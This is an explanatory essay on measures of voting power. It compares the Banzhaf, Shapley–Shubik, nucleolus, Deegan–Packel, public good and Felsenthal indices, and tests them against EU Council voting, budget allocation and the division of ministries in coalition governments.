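Measures of power concentration that use only shares also miss how easily a voting rule lets proposals pass. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) proposes one that gives nine voters the same score under unanimity as under simple majority, since both rules treat all nine alike. The paper acknowledges this omission and leaves a formal measure of how easily proposals pass to future research. Coleman's power to act already seems to capture much of this, as it is 1/512 under unanimity and 1/2 under simple majority.

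### Do people vote like coin tosses?

All these figures treat each vote as the toss of a fair coin. The assumption has its largest practical effect when citizens elect governments and the governments then vote in a council. Suppose a country has *n* voters, where *n* is odd. A citizen is decisive at home if the others split evenly, and for coin tosses the probability of this is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

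A citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote within their own country is about 0.0008 with a million voters and about 0.0004 with four million. The citizen's influence on the final decision is this chance multiplied by the country's influence in the council. For citizens of both countries to have equal influence, the larger country therefore needs twice as much influence in the council, as the square-root rule prescribes.

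*Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025) points out that the multiplication works only if exactly one of any two opposing camps has enough votes to win. Majority rule among an odd number of voters meets this condition. A two-thirds requirement doesn't, because both camps can fall short, so the country votes yes in the council less than half the time and no longer acts like a fair coin. The paper gives an extended measure for such cases.

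Even where the multiplication holds, the formula for the citizen's chance may be wrong. If people vote like independent coin tosses, an electorate a hundred times as large should have a typical percentage margin a tenth as wide. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this on the presidential vote in every US state from 1960 to 2000, fitting a curve in which the margin varies as a power of the number of voters. Coin tosses imply a power of −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16. At that rate, an electorate a hundred times as large has a margin about half as wide.

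Gelman and colleagues found much the same in elections to US state legislatures, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and in European national elections from 1950 to 1998. Overall the exponent was around −0.1, so margins hardly depended on the size of the electorate. This is because voters move together. A recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a region or a whole country, and adding more voters doesn't average the shift away. To test this, they removed the national swings from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts at random into imaginary states, which broke up the state and regional swings as well. The best-fitting exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if each vote were an independent coin toss.

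If margins don't shrink with size, a citizen's chance of being decisive falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. Votes in proportion to population are then about fair, and square-root weights give people in large countries too little influence. Penrose thought that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. A rule based on the fitted power of −0.1 would give it about 63 times as many. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend that rule, partly because simple proportionality is close to it and easier to explain.

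Defenders reply, as they did to Garrett and Tsebelis, that an a priori measure is meant for judging rules, not predicting votes. Leech defends the coin tosses without appealing to ignorance. He argues that each voter has a right to vote either way, so each combination of votes should count once. Gelman and colleagues answer that treating all voters equally is different from treating all combinations equally. A model can treat all voters alike and still let neighbors tend to agree, and such models can produce 1/√*n*, 1/*n* or anything in between. They accept a priori rules but want them to fit the world on average.

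The defense works well for a figure like France's 5/16, which describes what the 1958 rule allowed France to do. The election data aren't evidence against that figure, since they include no votes taken inside a council. Gelman himself used coin tosses in his work on blocs, reasoning that they represent a lack of information about how legislators will vote. The square-root rule is harder to defend this way, because it is meant to give actual citizens equal influence and does so only if millions of people vote independently. A designer may know nothing about future issues and still know that big electorates don't split much more evenly than small ones. Napel reports that theory also favors proportionality over square roots when voters choose along a range of policies and people in the same country tend to have similar views.

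### Newer measures of influence

One recent proposal keeps the votes independent but changes the probability that a member votes yes. Ontario County in New York has a board of 21 supervisors, and since a 1967 court decision such boards have had to match each member's voting power to population. For decisions that need three quarters of the vote, the best weights that de Raaij and colleagues could find gave the Town of Victor 26.5 percent of the weight for 14.1 percent of the people. Victor's Banzhaf index almost exactly matched its share of the population. But under that quota, any member with more than a quarter of the weight has a veto. Only Victor got one, although the next largest town had 12.6 percent of the population.

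De Raaij and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that members vote by tossing fair coins. If everyone says yes half the time, the yes votes nearly always come to about half the weight, so the index depends on the rare occasions when they get near three quarters. Their "adaptive Banzhaf" index instead has each member say yes with a probability equal to the quota. They prove that as the number of members grows and each member's share of the weight shrinks, this is the only fixed probability for which the ratio of any two members' powers approaches the ratio of their weights. In real New York counties, the index also produced weights much closer to proportional. Undeserved vetoes can still arise with the new index, but only in contrived examples.

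The adaptive index seems a good tool for its purpose, choosing weights once the quota is fixed, but it would be a poor one for choosing the quota. With three equal voters, a quota of 90 percent requires unanimity. Each voter is then assumed to say yes with probability 0.9, and so is decisive with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 under majority rule. Unanimity would appear to give everybody more influence, but only because the calculation assumes that nearly everybody agrees.

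*Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) also drops the assumption that all coalitions are equally likely, this time by making a coalition more probable the better its members fit together. It gives the same result as the ordinary measure when all coalitions are equally cohesive. But the paper assumes the formula that turns cohesion into probability instead of deriving it from a theory of how coalitions form, and a user would still have to estimate how cohesive each coalition is.

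Other recent work reaches the Penrose–Banzhaf measure in new ways. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* counts the outcomes that a person can bring about, given what everyone else does. In a yes-or-no vote, the count is 2 for a decisive voter and 1 for anyone else, so on average it is 1 plus the probability of being decisive, or 21/16 for France in 1958. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) measures how far one person can help or harm another. When its measure is applied to a voter's effect on her own payoff and averaged over all possible preferences with equal weight, the result is proportional to the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. Both approaches extend to choices with more than two outcomes, which the original formula can't handle.

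Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, argue that a voter can affect the outcome without being decisive. If three people all vote yes under majority rule, none of them is decisive, yet the proposal passes because of their votes. The recursive measure gives partial credit in such cases. It starts from the actual votes and removes supporters of the result one at a time, at random, as long as the result survives. A voter's credit is the probability that they end up decisive. With three yes votes, removing one person leaves two who are both decisive, so each of the three gets a credit of 2/3. Averaged over all eight ways the three can vote, a voter's power under majority rule is 2/3, compared with 1/2 on the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

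Abizadeh and Vetta show that their measure meets a list of conditions that might be expected of any measure of voting power, such as giving a dummy no power. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) adds conditions about voters with a veto and treats the results as support for the measure. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, a short account for general readers, makes the larger claim that the measure explains why members of a permanent minority have less power than others even though their votes have equal weight. Since a priori measures give equal votes equal power, the claim depends on a version of the measure that uses information about how people actually vote.

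Ingham and Kolodny (2023) argue in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* that partial credit doesn't produce this result. In their example, 2,000,001 white voters always support white supremacy in a referendum and 1,000,000 black voters always oppose it. A white voter who votes yes shares the credit with 2,000,000 others, and a black voter who switched to yes would share it with 2,000,001. Neither gets any credit for voting no. The two therefore have practically the same power, whatever else is wrong with the arrangement.

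One could avoid this by supposing that if one white voter had voted no, the others would have too, since the same social causes shape all their votes. Ingham and Kolodny reply with the example of a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. If he had not prayed, the forecast would have been dry, and it probably wouldn't have rained. The same reasoning would therefore imply that he has the power to make it rain. To find out what a person can do, one has to suppose that the person acted differently while everything before the action stayed the same.

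On that understanding, a voter who is usually in the minority can even have more power than one who is usually in the majority. Ingham and Kolodny describe five voters under majority rule. Usually voter 1 stands alone against the other four, but with some probability *p*, less than one half, voters 2 and 3 join her against voters 4 and 5. Whenever *p* is above 3/23, she has more power than voter 5, even with partial credit, because in every three-to-two split her vote is decisive and his is not.

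## Calculating a share of the prize and comparing the results

A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings of the voters in which that voter is the pivot, the one who completes a winning coalition.

For the Council of 1958 we can leave out Luxembourg, because inserting it into an order never changes who the pivot is. The other five states can join in 120 orders. France is the pivot in the 24 orders where it comes fourth, since any three of the others have 8 or 10 votes and France's 4 bring the total to at least 12. It is also the pivot in the 4 orders where it comes third behind Germany and Italy, so its index is 28/120, or 14/60. Belgium is the pivot in the 18 orders where it comes fourth and a large state comes last, so its index is 9/60. If the Netherlands comes last instead, the three large states have reached the quota before Belgium joins. If the Council had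 been dividing a million dollars, the index would predict about $233,000 for each large state, $150,000 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and nothing for Luxembourg.

The general formula is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *s* is the number of voters in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before voter *i*. Everything else is the same as in the Penrose–Banzhaf formula, which gives every set of other voters equal weight. Here the weight depends on the size of the set. With five voters, as Napel points out, a set of two others counts for 1/30, while the empty set and the set of all four others count for 1/5 each. Neither formula ever gives a decisive vote a weight of zero, so the two measures are zero for exactly the same voters, the dummies.

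### Shapley's axioms

Shapley derived his value from conditions that a reasonable division should meet, not from a study of how people bargain. He proved that only one division meets them. For voting rules, there are four conditions: the shares add up to the whole prize; they depend on voters' positions under the rule, not on their names; a dummy gets nothing; and the transfer axiom links a voter's shares under different rules.

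Suppose there are three members, A, B and C. If a proposal needs the votes of A and B, then C is a dummy and gets nothing, while A and B are in the same position and get half each. Likewise, if it needs A and C, those two get half each, and if it needs all three, each gets a third. These cases don't require the transfer axiom, but it is needed when a proposal must have the votes of A and at least one of the other two. Such a proposal passes if it would pass under "A and B" or under "A and C". The transfer axiom says that a voter's shares under any two rules have the same sum as the voter's shares under two others: the rule that passes whatever both would pass, and the rule that passes whatever at least one would pass. A's share must therefore be 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, which leaves 1/6 each for B and C. Counting orders gives the same answer, because A is the pivot in the four orders out of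 six in which A does not come first. One can build up every voting rule from simpler ones in this way, so the axioms determine the index completely.

In 1954 Shapley and Shubik claimed that any other way of assigning power would lead to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the claim was false as stated. Shapley's proof covered all cooperative games and involved adding games together, but the sum of two voting rules is not a voting rule. Pradeep Dubey gave a correct proof in 1975 using the transfer axiom, which Felsenthal and Machover do not find compelling as a condition on voting power.

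Their doubt seems justified, at least where there is a prize. Haimanko states the axiom more clearly: when extra coalitions become able to win, the change in each voter's power depends only on which coalitions those are. In the example, letting A and C win without B adds 1/6 to A's share, whether or not A could already win with B alone. In real bargaining, whether A already has B as a possible partner should make a large difference. If it does, B and C may underbid each other until A keeps almost everything.

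The Penrose–Banzhaf measure also satisfies the transfer axiom, does not depend on voters' names and assigns zero to dummies. The only one of Shapley's axioms it does not satisfy is the requirement that the figures add up to 1.

The axiom about dummies does the most to define P-power. Under this axiom, a member whose vote is never needed gets no share of the prize. The other governments might have given Luxembourg a share out of friendship or a sense of fairness, but the axiom excludes this. It would also assign nothing to an outsider who was added to the list of voters but given no votes, however much that person stood to gain. The axiom is a decision about what to count as power and is not based on observations of how people divide money.

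### Why the orders are not a theory of bargaining

In the calculation, members line up at random to vote yes, and the pivot takes the entire prize. Felsenthal and Machover call this model "highly unrealistic" as a description of events, and Machover notes that Shapley and Shubik themselves considered it only a convenient device. Suppose the states join in the order Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Italy. France would collect the million dollars, and the three states before it would get nothing. Those three would do better to agree in advance on a division with Italy, which has 4 votes, the same as France.

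Haimanko adds that votes may be secret or simultaneous, in which case there is no order and no pivot. Some members may never agree to vote yes. If members vote openly one after another, each has a reason to wait until its own vote would decide the outcome, so the order won't be random.

In Napel's more sympathetic version, the members who like a proposal most support it early. The pivot is the least enthusiastic member whose vote the proposal needs, so the others have to win the pivot over with concessions on the details. This is plausible for a law on fishing but not for the division of a million dollars, since nobody is enthusiastic about a division before knowing their own share. Napel recommends the Shapley–Shubik index for decisions in which preferences vary along a scale, such as left to right, and a different tool for dividing money. The best justification for the usual measure of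 P-power is therefore based on influence.

That leaves only the axioms to support the index as a measure of P-power. Felsenthal and Machover observe that, to accept the index on that basis, one must believe that the axioms are reasonable and that no equally reasonable axiom conflicts with them.

### One large member among small ones

The difference between influence and share is small in the Council of 1958, where France has a Banzhaf index of 0.238 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.233. It is much larger in a council with one member with 4 votes, six members with 1 vote each, and a quota of 6.

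The large member is decisive when between two and five of the small members vote yes, which happens in 56 of their 64 possible splits, so its influence is 0.875. A small member is decisive when the others cast exactly five yes votes. This happens in 5 splits where the large member and one other small member vote yes, and in 1 split where the other five small members vote yes and the large member votes no. A small member's influence is therefore 6/64, or 0.094. Dividing each member's count by the total for all seven members, 92, gives Banzhaf indices of 56/92, or 0.609, for the large member and 6/92, or 0.065, for each small one.

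If the seven members join in a random order, the large member is the pivot when it comes third, fourth, fifth or sixth. Its Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 4/7 (0.571). The six small members split the remaining 3/7 equally, so each has an index of 1/14 (0.071).

If the council is dividing a million dollars, the Shapley–Shubik index predicts about $571,000 for the large member. That member's Banzhaf index of 0.609 is a share of influence, not a competing forecast. Napel notes that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index rank members consistently under any weighted rule, so here they differ only in the size of the gap between members.

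The gap between influence and share grows when there are more small members. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, one investor owns 400 of them, 600 people own one each, and a proposal needs 501 votes. The investor is decisive if between 101 and 500 of the small shareholders vote yes. If each small shareholder votes by tossing a coin, the number of yes votes is nearly always within 40 of 300, so the investor's influence is practically 1. But in a random order of all the shareholders, the number who come before the investor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 600. The investor is the pivot for 400 of those 601 numbers, which gives an index of 0.666.

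As the small shareholders become countless, the investor's influence approaches 1 and the Shapley–Shubik share approaches 2/3. More generally, a holder with a fraction *h* of the votes, where *h* is less than one half, has a share that approaches

$$\frac{h}{1-h}$$

The small shareholders who come before the holder together have between 0 and 1 − *h* of the votes, with every amount equally likely. The holder is the pivot if they have between 1/2 − *h* and 1/2, which has probability *h*/(1 − *h*), so a holder with 10 percent can expect a ninth of the prize. This holder's influence also approaches 1 as the number of small shareholders grows, because their coin-toss votes split so evenly that 10 percent almost always decides the outcome.

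This limit depends heavily on the assumption that the small voters act independently. If they share a bias that varies from one proposal to the next, as in Straffin's model, the holder of 40 percent is decisive only when the bias lies between 1/6 and 5/6. The probability of this is 2/3, which equals the holder's share of the prize. A large shareholder's influence therefore depends on whether the small shareholders tend to react to the same news.

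In bodies without any large member, by contrast, the ratio of any two members' powers comes closer to the ratio of their votes as the body grows, under certain conditions and for both measures. The conditions exclude cases such as a body in which one member has 1 vote, all the others have 2 and a simple majority decides. However large that body becomes, the member with 1 vote is a dummy when the total number of members is even and has the same power as everyone else when it is odd. Felsenthal and Machover say that Riker, Shapley and Irwin Mann predicted that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik techniques would give similar results for large numbers of voters, but this fails when a few heavy voters face many very small ones. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, found that under the Banzhaf index there is no limit to how far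 large players' proportion of the power can exceed their proportion of the votes.

### Dividing the prize within minimal coalitions

Other share measures begin with an assumption about which coalitions will form. John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed one in 1978. They assumed that only minimal winning coalitions form, that all are equally likely, and that the members of each divide the prize equally. The seven-member council has sixteen such coalitions. Fifteen consist of the large member and two small ones, and one consists of all six small members. The large member gets a third of the prize in fifteen of the sixteen, so its Deegan–Packel index is 5/16, or 0.313.

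Holler's public good index counts how many of the same coalitions each member belongs to, without dividing a prize within them. The large member belongs to fifteen and each small member to six. These memberships add up to 51, so the large member's index is 15/51, or 0.294.

The assumption that a coalition has no superfluous members makes some sense if there is a prize, because expelling such a member leaves more for the rest. Felsenthal and Machover find no convincing argument for the Deegan–Packel index's other two assumptions, that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely and that their members share the prize equally. Machover points out that one minimal winning coalition may consist of a few large members and another of very many small ones, and it would be strange if they were always equally likely to form. Equal division is just as doubtful in the seven-member council, because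 the large member needs only two of the six small members, and a small member about to be left out would gladly accept much less than a third of the prize.

Both indices can also give a member with more votes a smaller share. In Napel's example, five members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and the quota is 51. The member with 20 votes belongs to two minimal winning coalitions, while each member with 15 belongs to three. The public good index therefore gives the member with 20 votes 2/15 of the prize and each member with 15 votes 3/15. The Deegan–Packel index also gives the member with 20 votes a smaller share than those with 15. Felsenthal and Machover reject both indices partly for this reason. Napel is more tolerant of such reversals, which are rare, and suggests that they may reveal something interesting about the rules that produce them.

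### The nucleolus and the Baron–Ferejohn model

One way to find a more stable division of the prize is to ask which members would gain by overturning a proposed one. If the seven-member council adopts the Shapley–Shubik shares, the six small members together receive 3/7 of the prize. But they have six votes, enough to take everything, so they could gain 4/7 by acting together. The large member and any two small ones together receive 5/7, so they could gain 2/7 in the same way. Under any division, some winning coalition could do better, because no member belongs to every winning coalition.

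The game theorist David Schmeidler introduced the nucleolus in 1969. It is the division that makes the largest of these possible gains as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In this council it gives the large member 0.4 and each small member 0.1, in proportion to their votes. The six small members together could then gain 0.4, and so could the large member with any two small ones. Where A needs either B or C, the nucleolus gives A the whole prize, which matches the idea that B and C will underbid each other.

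David Baron and John Ferejohn modeled the bargaining itself in 1989. In their model, a member picked at random proposes a division of the prize. If a winning coalition accepts it, the bargaining ends. Otherwise, a proposer is again picked at random. To form a winning coalition, the proposer seeks the partners who will together accept the least, and offers each only as much as that partner could expect to get if the proposal failed.

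Suppose the seven members are dividing a million dollars in this way, they lose nothing by delay, and each member's chance of proposing is proportional to its votes. In equilibrium a vote costs $100,000. The large member proposes 40 percent of the time, pays two small members $100,000 each and keeps $800,000. A small member who proposes needs five more votes and keeps $500,000. It can buy them at the same price from five small members or from the large member and one small one. In equilibrium small proposers include the large member a third of the time. The large member receives $800,000 in 40 percent of cases, $400,000 in 20 percent and nothing in the rest, which averages $400,000.

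That average is the same if all seven have an equal chance of proposing, because the large member proposes less often but small proposers include it more often. If it asked for more than four small members together would accept, proposers would include those four instead, and if it asked for less, every proposer would want it. Competition for partners therefore determines how much of the prize a vote earns. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2005), in *Legislative bargaining under weighted voting*, used a model of this kind and found that each voter's expected payoff is proportional to her votes, unlike in analyses derived from cooperative game theory.

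The result has exceptions. Montero (2016), in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, showed that payoffs are proportional only if there is enough variety among the winning coalitions with the fewest votes. In particular, every party must belong to at least one of them. Luxembourg would have failed this test in 1958, because those coalitions had exactly 12 votes and none could include it. Passing the test is not sufficient, however. In Montero's example of three parties with 40, 40 and 20 seats, any two have a majority, so all three are in the same position. If each party asked for a share of the prize proportional to its seats, both large parties would want the small one as a partner, and this demand would raise the share it could ask for.

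Montero also notes that proportionality in large bodies need not extend to the smaller ones that people usually study. In *Bargaining in weighted majority games*, she tested her condition on seat distributions in European parliaments and found that it held around 60 percent of the time.

Napel considers the nucleolus the most suitable tool for committees that mainly divide money, partly because of another theorem of Montero's. If members' chances of proposing equal their shares in the nucleolus, they receive exactly those shares on average in the Baron–Ferejohn model. Some bargaining models lead to the Shapley–Shubik index instead, but Napel finds them less natural. In these models, the voting rule affects only who gets to propose next, and a proposal needs everyone's consent whatever the quota is.

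A dummy, a member whose vote never affects the outcome, can still gain from the right to make proposals. If Luxembourg were sometimes picked at random to propose, it could offer the three large states just enough to win their votes and keep the rest. Its expected share would then be positive, though it would still be a dummy. The Baron–Ferejohn model satisfies the axiom about dummies only if dummies never get to propose.

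### Felsenthal's postulates

In *A Well-Behaved Index of a Priori P-Power for Simple N-Person Games*, Felsenthal (2016) drew up six postulates that seemed compelling for any index of P-power and checked the existing indices against them. He reported that, as far as he knew, every index proposed until then violated at least one.

- A dummy gets nothing, a dictator gets everything, and a member with a veto gets at least as much as one without.
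- A member with more votes does not get less than a member with fewer.
- A member does not gain by giving votes to somebody else.
- A member does not lose by annexing another member's votes. This follows from the postulate about giving votes away.
- If the smallest winning coalition has *k* members, anyone with a veto gets at least 1/*k*.
- If a new member with a veto joins and nothing else changes, the old members' shares keep the same proportions to one another.

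The Deegan–Packel and public good indices violate the postulate about having more votes, as the example of the member with 20 votes shows. The Banzhaf index violates the postulate about giving votes away. In the five-member example of Turnovec and colleagues, the largest member's Banzhaf index rises when it gives up a vote, even if that vote goes to the member with 4 votes.

The Shapley–Shubik index violates the last postulate, and Machover calls the violation "flagrant". When a proposal needs the consent of A and at least one of B and C, the index gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each, so the ratio of A's share to B's is 4 to 1. If a fourth member, D, joins and every proposal also needs D's consent, A and D get 5/12 each and B and C get 1/12 each, which raises the ratio to 5 to 1. D can obstruct A, B and C equally, so it's hard to see why D's arrival should increase A's share relative to B's.

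Felsenthal's own index considers only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. It treats these as equally likely and divides the prize equally within each. If there are *p* of them, each has *k* members, and voter *i* belongs to *p*ᵢ, the index is

$$\frac{p_i}{p\,k}$$

Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, explain that winners who divide a fixed prize equally each get more if there are fewer of them, and that a small group can reach agreement more easily. In the seven-member council, the smallest winning coalitions consist of the large member and two small ones, so the large member gets 1/3 and each small member gets 1/9.

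The table compares the measures for that council and for the Council of 1958. The Banzhaf index is included only for comparison. Luxembourg scores 0 on every measure.

| Measure | Large member (4 of 10 votes) | Each small member (1 of 10) | France (4 of 17) | Belgium (2 of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 0.609 | 0.065 | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.571 | 0.071 | 0.233 | 0.150 |
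| Nucleolus | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Felsenthal's index | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Deegan–Packel index | 0.313 | 0.115 | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| Public good index | 0.294 | 0.118 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Felsenthal's index meets all six postulates but produces some strange results. In 1958 the only winning coalition with three members was France, Germany and Italy, so the index gives Belgium and the Netherlands nothing, although neither was a dummy. In the company with 1,000 shares, the smallest winning coalitions contain the investor and 101 small shareholders, so the investor, who owns 40 percent of the shares, can expect 1/102 of the prize. The index also assumes that these coalitions are equally likely and that their members divide the prize equally, two assumptions that Felsenthal and Machover had criticized in the Deegan–Packel index.

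Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues have extended the index to members of standing alliances, which first bargain with each other and then divide their winnings internally. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had formed such an alliance in 1958, it would have had 5 votes. Any three of the four parties could then have passed a proposal, so each party would have received 1/4 of the prize. Belgium and the Netherlands would have split their alliance's share and received 1/8 each instead of nothing. Luxembourg would still have received nothing, because the other two could have supplied all the votes the alliance needed.

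Felsenthal asked whether any other index meets his postulates, and many do. One of them gives every member with a veto 1/*k* and divides the remainder equally among all the other members who are not dummies. If one member can pass proposals alone and the others are all dummies, that member gets everything. In the seven-member council nobody has a veto, so every member gets 1/7, including the one with 4 votes. Any weighted average of this index and Felsenthal's also meets the postulates, so the postulates determine very little about how the prize should be divided.

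### Does P-power have a consistent form?

Felsenthal and Machover doubt that P-power has a consistent mathematical form, so they suggest that the Shapley–Shubik index may not be a valid measure of any kind of a priori power. Only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies Shapley's four axioms, but it can change the proportions between the old members' power when a member with a veto joins. No index can therefore satisfy the axioms and also preserve those proportions, which seems to support Felsenthal and Machover's view.

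The conflict among the five conditions doesn't show that P-power is incoherent. The transfer axiom is the least convincing of the five, and Felsenthal's index meets the other four, so dropping that axiom removes the conflict. But too many consistent measures remain. In the seven-member council, a member's expected share of a million dollars ranges from $294,000 to $571,000 depending on the measure, or is $143,000 under the index that ignores the extra votes.

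Napel quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who compared different solution concepts to road maps and geological maps of the same place. This is a good defense of having several measures if each one describes a different aspect of power. It works less well for P-power, which is by definition the share of the prize that a voter can expect, because two measures that give different values for the same share cannot both be correct.

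Adding postulates is unlikely to settle the matter, because intuitions about how a share must behave are not very reliable. In Montero's bargaining model, two parties sometimes have the same expected payoff even though one has more possible partners. A party may ask for little and still receive no offers, and coalitions may form with more members than they need. An existing member may gain when a new one joins. These results would look like defects in an index, but in the model they follow from sensible bargaining.

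Calculating a member's share requires knowing how the bargaining works. Under the Baron–Ferejohn procedure the large member expects $400,000, and one can calculate how that would change if the proposer were chosen differently. Laboratory experiments can test whether people following such a procedure divide money as the model predicts. Felsenthal and Machover therefore seem to be right to doubt P-power in the strict a priori sense, because the voting rule alone does not determine a share, but their doubt does not apply to a committee whose bargaining procedure is known.

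## Testing whether prizes follow voting strength

An index of P-power estimates how much of a prize a voter will get, so researchers can test it against what voters actually receive. They have looked at government spending and at the ministries in coalition governments, and they have paid volunteers to divide small sums of money in a laboratory.

### The EU budget

Most EU spending goes to farming and poorer regions, so a country's share of the budget may depend on its need. It may also depend on its voting power, because the Council's members vote on the budget and each wants more of it. Kauppi, Widgren and Carrillo (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, tested both explanations on data from 1976 to 2001. They attributed at least 60 percent of the spending to "selfish power politics" and the rest to need. When they used measures of power that allow for similar preferences and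 cooperation between countries, power explained as much as 90 percent.

The higher figure is weak evidence about a priori power, because a measure that takes into account which countries cooperate has more ways to fit the data and no longer describes the voting rule alone.

In 2015, Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, extended the data to 2012. This gave them 575 observations, each for one country in one year. They related a country's budget share to its power in the Council, its share of the EU's agricultural production, and its income per head as a multiple of the EU average. They measured power first by the Shapley–Shubik index and then by the nucleolus, and the simplest version of their analysis gave these two equations:

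$$\text{budget share}=0.006+0.545\,\text{power}_{\text{SS}}+0.352\,\text{farming}-0.005\,\text{income}$$

$$\text{budget share}=0.022+0.221\,\text{power}_{\text{nucleolus}}+0.504\,\text{farming}-0.010\,\text{income}$$

Budget shares and power shares each add up to roughly 1, so the coefficient on power in the equation is roughly the fraction of the budget allocated in proportion to power. That fraction is 55 percent with the Shapley–Shubik index and 22 percent with the nucleolus.

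Suppose a country has a tenth of the power by either measure, a tenth of the agricultural production and an average income. The first equation predicts that it will receive 9.1 percent of the budget and the second predicts 8.5 percent. The forecasts hardly differ, but power accounts for 5.5 percentage points in the first and only 2.2 in the second. The equations also fit the data about equally well, explaining 88 and 84 percent of the variation, and the gap shrinks to one percentage point once they allow for the growing number of members.

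Zaporozhets and colleagues prefer the nucleolus and conclude that power matters less than the earlier study found, but their statistical case for the nucleolus is weak. Using a method better suited to shares, they compared the two versions on a standard score of fit, where lower is better. When they adjusted the budget for the United Kingdom's rebate and similar payments, the nucleolus scored 269.7 and the Shapley–Shubik index scored 271.4. Without the adjustment, the Shapley–Shubik index did slightly better, with 269.6 against 269.8.

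The nucleolus was also wrong as a forecast of shares for part of the period. Under the 1973 weights, it gave a quarter of the power to each of the four large members and nothing to the other five, although none of the five was a dummy. Yet every member received some money in every year of the data. If Ireland has no power, only its farms and low income can account for its money in the equation. Zaporozhets and colleagues acknowledge that these zeros may partly explain why power seems less important in their results.

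Neither equation includes population. Large countries have more people and more votes, so a budget that paid the same amount per head would look partly like a reward for power. Raw votes predicted budget shares less well than the power indices did, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The Banzhaf index explained about as much of the variation as the other two, although many other variables had no significant effect when it was used. The budget data therefore can't show whether money follows a country's share of influence or its bargaining strength.

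Power probably affects the budget, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Across all the versions, an extra percentage point of power goes with 0.125 to 0.768 extra percentage points of the budget. Petróczy and Csató (2026) still cite the 90 percent figure, but add that the true role of power may be smaller, though certainly significant.

### What Luxembourg should have received

Luxembourg would be the sharpest test, because its Shapley–Shubik index was zero from 1958 until the weights changed in 1973. Both studies begin in 1976, so neither covers those years. A large payment to Luxembourg would not have refuted the index by itself, since money paid under a fixed formula for farms or regions isn't a prize.

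It is also unclear what Luxembourg should have expected. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that Luxembourg was a dummy only when the Council decided by qualified majority on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Otherwise, the same four-member requirement applied as under the coal and steel treaty. Luxembourg could also have gained power through its close ties with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had chosen a position by majority vote among themselves and then cast their five votes together, each would have had a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.1.

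In 1965 France began to boycott Council meetings. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, helped end the boycott with a compromise that required negotiations to continue whenever a decision threatened a member's vital interests. This gave every member an informal veto. If all six could veto any decision, the index would give Luxembourg a sixth of the prize, the same as France.

Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009) calculate in *Gaining Power through Enlargement* what Luxembourg could gain from the right to make proposals. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, with every country equally likely to propose, Luxembourg would keep 28.6 percent of the prize when it proposed, after giving 23.8 percent to each of the three large states. Since it would propose one time in six, it would receive 4.8 percent on average. The same voting weights can therefore imply a share of 0, 4.8, 10 or 16.7 percent, depending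 on the assumptions about alliances, vetoes and proposals.

When Greece joined in 1981, the usual indices implied that Luxembourg gained power. The Baron–Ferejohn model implied that Luxembourg's share fell from 6.3 to 4 percent and that the six largest existing members gained slightly. According to Drouvelis and colleagues, the 2004 study's data show that Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom received larger budget shares after Greece joined. The model had predicted small gains for Italy and the United Kingdom, but a fall from 7.1 to 4 percent for Ireland. It is hard to conclude much from this, because other things changed at the same time and the budget may not include everything members were bargaining over.

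### Ministries in coalition governments

Coalition governments seem to offer a cleaner test, because the governing parties divide a known number of ministries among themselves. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that the members of a coalition divide what they win in proportion to the votes each contributes. Political scientists call this Gamson's law, and studies of real governments have often supported it.

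In a parliament of 99 seats where two parties have 45 each and a third has 9, any two parties have a majority, so the Shapley–Shubik index gives each party a third of the power. Under Gamson's law, a large party should always choose the small one as its partner, because the small party would claim only 9/54 of the ministries, or a sixth, while the other large party would claim half. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, the party that forms the government keeps two thirds of the prize and gives its partner a third, regardless of which has more seats.

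Studies of real governments have reached conflicting conclusions. In 2001 Paul Warwick and James Druckman found that parties' portions were mostly proportional to their seats, even after accounting for the greater importance of some ministries. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues analyzed similar data but measured each party by its bargaining strength instead of its seats. By this measure, all three parties in the example would count equally. They found that the party forming the government had an advantage.

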